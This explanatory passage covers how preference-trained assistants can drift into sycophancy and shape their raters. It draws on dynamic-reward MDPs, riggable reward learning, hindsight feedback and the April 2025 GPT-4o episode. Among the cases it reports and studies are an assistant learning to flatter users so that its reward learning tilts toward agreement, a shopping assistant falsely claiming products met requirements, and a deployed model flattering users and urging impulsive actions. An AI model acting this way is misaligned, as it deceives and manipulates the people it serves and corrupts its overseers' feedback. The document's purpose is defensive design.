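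The correction is also sensitive to sampling error. With 400 independent ratings, the newcomers' true win rate could plausibly be between 48 and 58 per cent. That range corresponds to policies that agree between about a third and 96 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, and between 48 and 58 per cent of the time at β = 1. Raising β would therefore make the result less sensitive to errors in the estimate, but the policy would also learn less from undisputed ratings.

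### Acceptance checks

Before it trains a full policy on the corrected scores, the company should compare the old and new preference models on considered judgements that it did not use to choose or tune the correction. It should measure average loss as well as accuracy, which counts only correct rankings. For this pair, the correction cuts the score gap from 0.49 to 0.12, but the agreeing answer still ranks first, so accuracy does not change. If 53 per cent of the held-out judgements favour the agreeing answer, the average loss falls from 0.708 to 0.691. The company should also train a small policy on each set of scores and read what it produces, because small differences in loss can lead to large differences in behaviour.

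The test cases should include some in which the user deserves agreement. Suppose a user has saved a year's costs and arranged to return to her job if the café fails, and 57 per cent of every group of raters prefer the supportive answer. With β = 0.1, the uncorrected policy supports her 94 per cent of the time. If the company subtracts 0.37 here as well, that falls to 29 per cent, although no group of raters wanted the change. Overall agreement would fall, and a test that measured only sycophancy would show an improvement. The company should report agreement separately for users who are right, users who are wrong and users whose plans are open to reasonable dispute. If agreement falls as much among users who are right as among those who are wrong, the penalty is too broad.

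The company also has to check which groups lose influence when it gives some raters less weight. Suppose it halves the weight of experienced raters, who make up 60 per cent of its older raters but only 30 per cent of its younger ones. The older group then loses 30 per cent of its total weight, while the younger group loses 15 per cent. Restoring the balance between age groups would fix this, provided the company has enough older newcomers to represent their group.

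The company can limit the damage further by discounting experienced raters only on comparisons where one answer agrees and the other does not. Their judgements of clarity, tact or practical detail may be as good as anyone's, and better than a newcomer's. If the corrected model predicts those judgements much worse than the old one did, the correction has removed more than the bias. The company should then narrow the correction and repeat the checks with new cases.

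## Keeping the next model from shaping its raters

The advice company's corrected reward can go wrong again in the next round. If the company judges the new policy by raters' later choices, the policy can succeed either by giving better advice or by changing raters until they prefer the advice it gives.

The company can select a model that shapes its raters without intending to. Suppose it tries five versions of the assistant for a month and keeps the one that people rate highest at the end. A version that gets people used to being agreed with has an advantage, and the company may choose it without knowing why it was rated highest. In 2024, Williams and colleagues showed that models trained on feedback from simulated users could learn to manipulate those users.

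A fixed preference model prevents this within one round, because the policy's answers cannot change scores that the company has already fitted. The problem returns when the company collects new ratings or trains directly on users' reactions.

### Rewards that change with the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process represents a system that acts in steps. At each step the system takes an action, the situation changes, and a fixed rule assigns a reward. In a DR-MDP the rule can change too. It consists of

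⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩,

where S is the set of possible situations, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ is the reward as someone in cognitive state θ (theta) would judge it. T gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action. An action can therefore change how the person judges later actions.

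In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views. Bob scores a step of conspiracy theories at −100 in his original state and at 100 as a believer. Suppose there are five steps, and doing nothing scores 0 in his original state. Showing him conspiracy theories every time totals 300 if each step is scored by the view he holds at that step, because he objects only to the first. The total is 500 if every step is scored by his final view and −500 if every step is scored by his initial view.

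Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards influence if later approval outweighs early objections |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied to every step | Can lock in early preferences or make the person unhappy later |
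| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have made at each step without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but preferences must develop as they would without the system | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step, with no regard for the future | Can reward influence that pays off at once, and limits what the system can do |
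| Privileged reward | That of one set of preferences the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other policy beats in some versions' ratings without being rated lower by others. In Bob's case, only inaction passes.

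Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. They also list it under myopic reward, since a rater usually judges a single response.

Another example shows that using initial preferences can be unsafe. Derek wants above all to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. A system that maximises his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, even after he has come to hate it.

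These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The failures occur even though the examples assume that the developer knows exactly how people's preferences change, so better measurement alone would not solve the problem. The developer would still have to decide which preferences count.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They propose allowing a limited amount of influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between people's expected preferences under the policy and under a baseline. A policy is acceptable only if

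Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t, and the sum of all the Δ(t) ≤ B.

B is a budget for total influence. The baseline can be something other than inaction, such as a human tutor's influence for an educational system.

Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on how fast preferences move, but their formula limits how far preferences are from the baseline, so they could move the whole permitted distance in one step. Because Δ compares averages, it can also miss shifts in opposite directions. This matters for personalised assistants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that these assistants could gradually move each user's preferences towards commercially or politically valuable ends.

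Kanwal and Tran add other conditions, such as not making people's factual beliefs less accurate. Another is that people should endorse the whole course of events afterwards, but they would judge it by preferences that the system may have changed. No experiments support the proposal, and it leaves the baseline, the distance measure and both limits for others to choose.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

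A system can also affect what it learns about its goal. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that pursue a reward while still learning what it is. They represent a learning process as P(R | h), the probability it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can only reveal facts that already determine the reward. In symbols,

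P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum covers every possible environment μ (mu), and P(R | μ) does not depend on what the agent does. If no such P(R | μ) exists, the process is influenceable.

A process is unriggable if the agent expects to learn the same reward function whatever policy it follows. This expected reward function is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities.

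Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is influenceable, because the child can change the outcome by choosing whom to ask, but unriggable, because the child cannot make either career more likely. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable.

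Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards. An unriggable process can still be unsafe. In one example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent can choose beforehand to be rewarded for losing. Each colour still has an even chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable, but the agent chooses to be rewarded for losing because losing is easier.

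Suppose the advice assistant learns from each user whether to aim for candour or agreement. It can earn a score of 1 for candour and 2 for agreement, which is easier to achieve. It can ask a plain question, "How frank should I be about your plan?", or a flattering one, "You've clearly thought this through, so shall I help you get started?" The plain question leads it to aim for agreement with probability 0.3, and the flattering one with probability 0.9. The expected scores are

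plain question: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3

flattering question: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

The process is riggable, and an assistant trained to maximise this score would learn to flatter. It would do so even if flattery lowered the score by 0.5 points under either aim, because it would still score 1.4 with flattery and only 1.3 without.

The company can remove the incentive by scoring the assistant by the aim that the plain question would have produced, whichever question the assistant asks. The expected score is then at most 1.3 with either question. Flattery can't raise it, and may lower it by leaving the assistant less sure of what the user wants.

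Armstrong and colleagues propose a general version of this fix, in which the agent pursues the reward it would have learned under a fixed default policy. In the parents' case, the default might be to ask the mother. They compared agents with and without the fix in a small simulated world where the banker's reward was 10 and the doctor's was 1. In one test, both agents were given the information that either parent would say doctor. The agent without the fix avoided asking, which left the question formally unsettled, and went for the banker's reward. It valued this plan at 4.9, but the plan earned −0.1 by the correct reward. The advice company would make a similar mistake if it stopped consulting its reference panel because it expected an unwelcome answer.

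Someone has to decide in advance which question is right for the fix to work. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If the company wants to improve the plain question later, it has to give up some of this protection. It also can only estimate what current raters would have said without exposure, using people outside the loop.

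### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

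The model's results on OpenAI's test datasets generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called wrong. It finished the release on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later.

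OpenAI then said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight and to consider a trial phase for volunteers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

This account supports the view that user approval can reward agreement. It does not show that the update changed what people wanted, since they may have enjoyed flattery from the start. Later events show how hard it can be to withdraw a model that people have grown attached to. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, paying customers objected so strongly that it reversed the decision within 24 hours.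 OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI officials had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. It also cites a *New York Times* report that managers had overridden an internal team's warning about sycophancy in a planned update because they prioritized user engagement metrics. OpenAI's account of the April update mentions testers' unease but no such warning.

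One user credited GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide, while a judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides and other serious harm involving ChatGPT users. Users' attachment to the model was therefore poor evidence of whether it was good for people. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has since claimed that GPT-5 reduced sycophantic replies by more than two-thirds compared with earlier models, and that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusions or dependence.

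### Rating advice after its consequences

Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make that guess too hopeful. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested hindsight feedback, which people or AI raters give after seeing the consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they used a language model to simulate them. The simulator can work without seeing the assistant's side of the conversation, so that the assistant cannot gain by making the simulator's predictions more hopeful.

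In the main test, an assistant helped shoppers choose between three products whose features only the assistant could see. Another language model played the shopper, simulated the outcome and supplied the ratings. When the assistant trained on immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose while the real value of the shoppers' choices fell below zero. One such assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the resolution a shopper needed. The assistant trained on hindsight ratings said that none of them did.

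Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of the two kinds of assistant. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements. A choice scored −1 if the product failed the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
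|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly distinguished the two assistants, so a company that collected only those would have missed the problem. But a television either has the required resolution or does not, whereas a café's success depends partly on luck, so one café's outcome is weaker evidence about the advice. Suppose 70 per cent of users are satisfied a year after good advice and 50 per cent are satisfied a year after poor advice. If the company initially thinks the advice is equally likely to be good or poor, one satisfied user raises the probability that it was good to only 58 per cent.

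Hindsight also corrects mistaken predictions better than it corrects changed values. If the assistant has taught a user to admire boldness, she may be proud of a café that failed. Her later rating then has the same weakness as final reward.

Delayed ratings can also block legitimate learning. If raters discover in March that users need a clearer warning about leases, a company that waits a year for outcomes will keep training on the old standard until the following March. Simulated outcomes are faster, but they leave out whatever the simulator ignores. Raters who have learned to consider the strain on a family could not reflect it in their ratings if the simulations showed only financial results. The company could use immediate ratings for clarity and tact, and delayed ones for claims about what will happen.

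### Keeping reference ratings fixed

The company could keep scoring new policies against ratings from before the first round. Changing current raters would then not raise a policy's score, but the old preferences would be locked in. Carroll and colleagues point out that even periodic retraining may not undo this lock-in, because people whose preferences the system has held in place may express them again.

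Fixed ratings also block legitimate change. The company could instead update the reference only when people outside the loop show the same change as its raters. In its anchor test, this rule would accept the 3-point rise among newcomers but reject the further 9 points among experienced raters, even if some of those points came from skill.

Some skills develop only through the work, so the company needs a way to make exceptions. Experienced raters could propose a change and give a reason for it, and people with little exposure could judge new cases with and without seeing that reason. If the reason changes their choices, the company has some grounds for updating the reference. Changes based on something raters have learned but cannot yet explain would have to wait until they can explain it.

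### Limiting optimisation

Limiting how far a policy can move in one round may not prevent a large change over several. With β = 1, a 60 per cent win rate multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by 1.5. If the company measures each round's departure from the previous policy and the ratings stay the same, four rounds raise that answer's share from 50 to about 84 per cent. If it measures from the original policy every time, the share stays at 60 per cent.

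The stricter limit also holds back improvement. Suppose raters learn to prefer answers that mention when a landlord can end a lease, which the original policy does 10 per cent of the time. With the same 60 per cent win rate, the stricter limit lets that share rise only to about 14 per cent, however many rounds the company runs. The looser limit would let it pass 90 per cent, but only after 11 rounds. A penalty aimed at unwarranted agreement would leave more room for such improvements.

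The company could also limit the horizon over which training counts reward, for instance by rewarding single answers instead of months of approval. Some influence takes many steps or raises reward only later, so training with a short horizon doesn't reward it. In a simple class of DR-MDPs, Carroll and colleagues prove that when the horizon is long enough, real-time reward always favours influence that leads to a higher average reward than any policy without influence.

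However, a short horizon can make other kinds of influence more attractive. Misleading headlines get clicks now but reduce readers' trust later, and a system that optimizes only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss. A short horizon can also prevent useful teaching, because an assistant that helps a user understand her accounts may annoy her at first and earn her approval only weeks later.

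### Deciding when to stop a round

A rising score is not a good reason to continue training. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted half the labels used to fit a preference model, then used the model to pick the highest-scoring of several answers. The scores of the chosen answers kept rising, but the answers were no better than ones picked at random. Asking raters to confirm their earlier choices may not help either. When Wu secretly swapped people's choices, they failed to notice 91 per cent of the time.

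The company could instead stop training on new ratings when its experienced raters' ratings move too far from newcomers', using Kanwal and Tran's limits as a starting point. Suppose it allows a gap of 5 percentage points on the anchors in any one round and a total of 12 across rounds. If the gaps are 2, 4 and 7 points, both the third gap and the total of 13 are over the limit. The company would then stop training and keep using the previous policy while it investigated.

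The limits need to allow for sampling error. If no true gap existed, the company would still measure a gap of at least 5 points about 8 per cent of the time with 400 independent ratings from each group in each round. Over four rounds with new samples, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 28 per cent. A single round would miss a true gap of 9 points about one time in eight.

After the GPT-4o episode, the company should also let testers delay a release when they notice something they cannot explain from the measurements. It should decide in advance who can lift the delay, write down the testers' concern and test it on new cases. Otherwise a team under pressure to launch can dismiss the concern because users in the trial were happy.

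This rule would sometimes stop legitimate learning, because experienced raters may differ from newcomers through skill, and testers may object to a change only because it is unfamiliar. After a stop, the company should therefore investigate rather than automatically reject the new ratings. If raters' preference for supportive answers depends on how well the user has planned, and less exposed people agree after seeing the reasons, the company can resume the round and reset the baseline. It should record the reset and keep the old baseline for comparison, because a series of individually reasonable resets could let preferences drift as far as they would with no limit.
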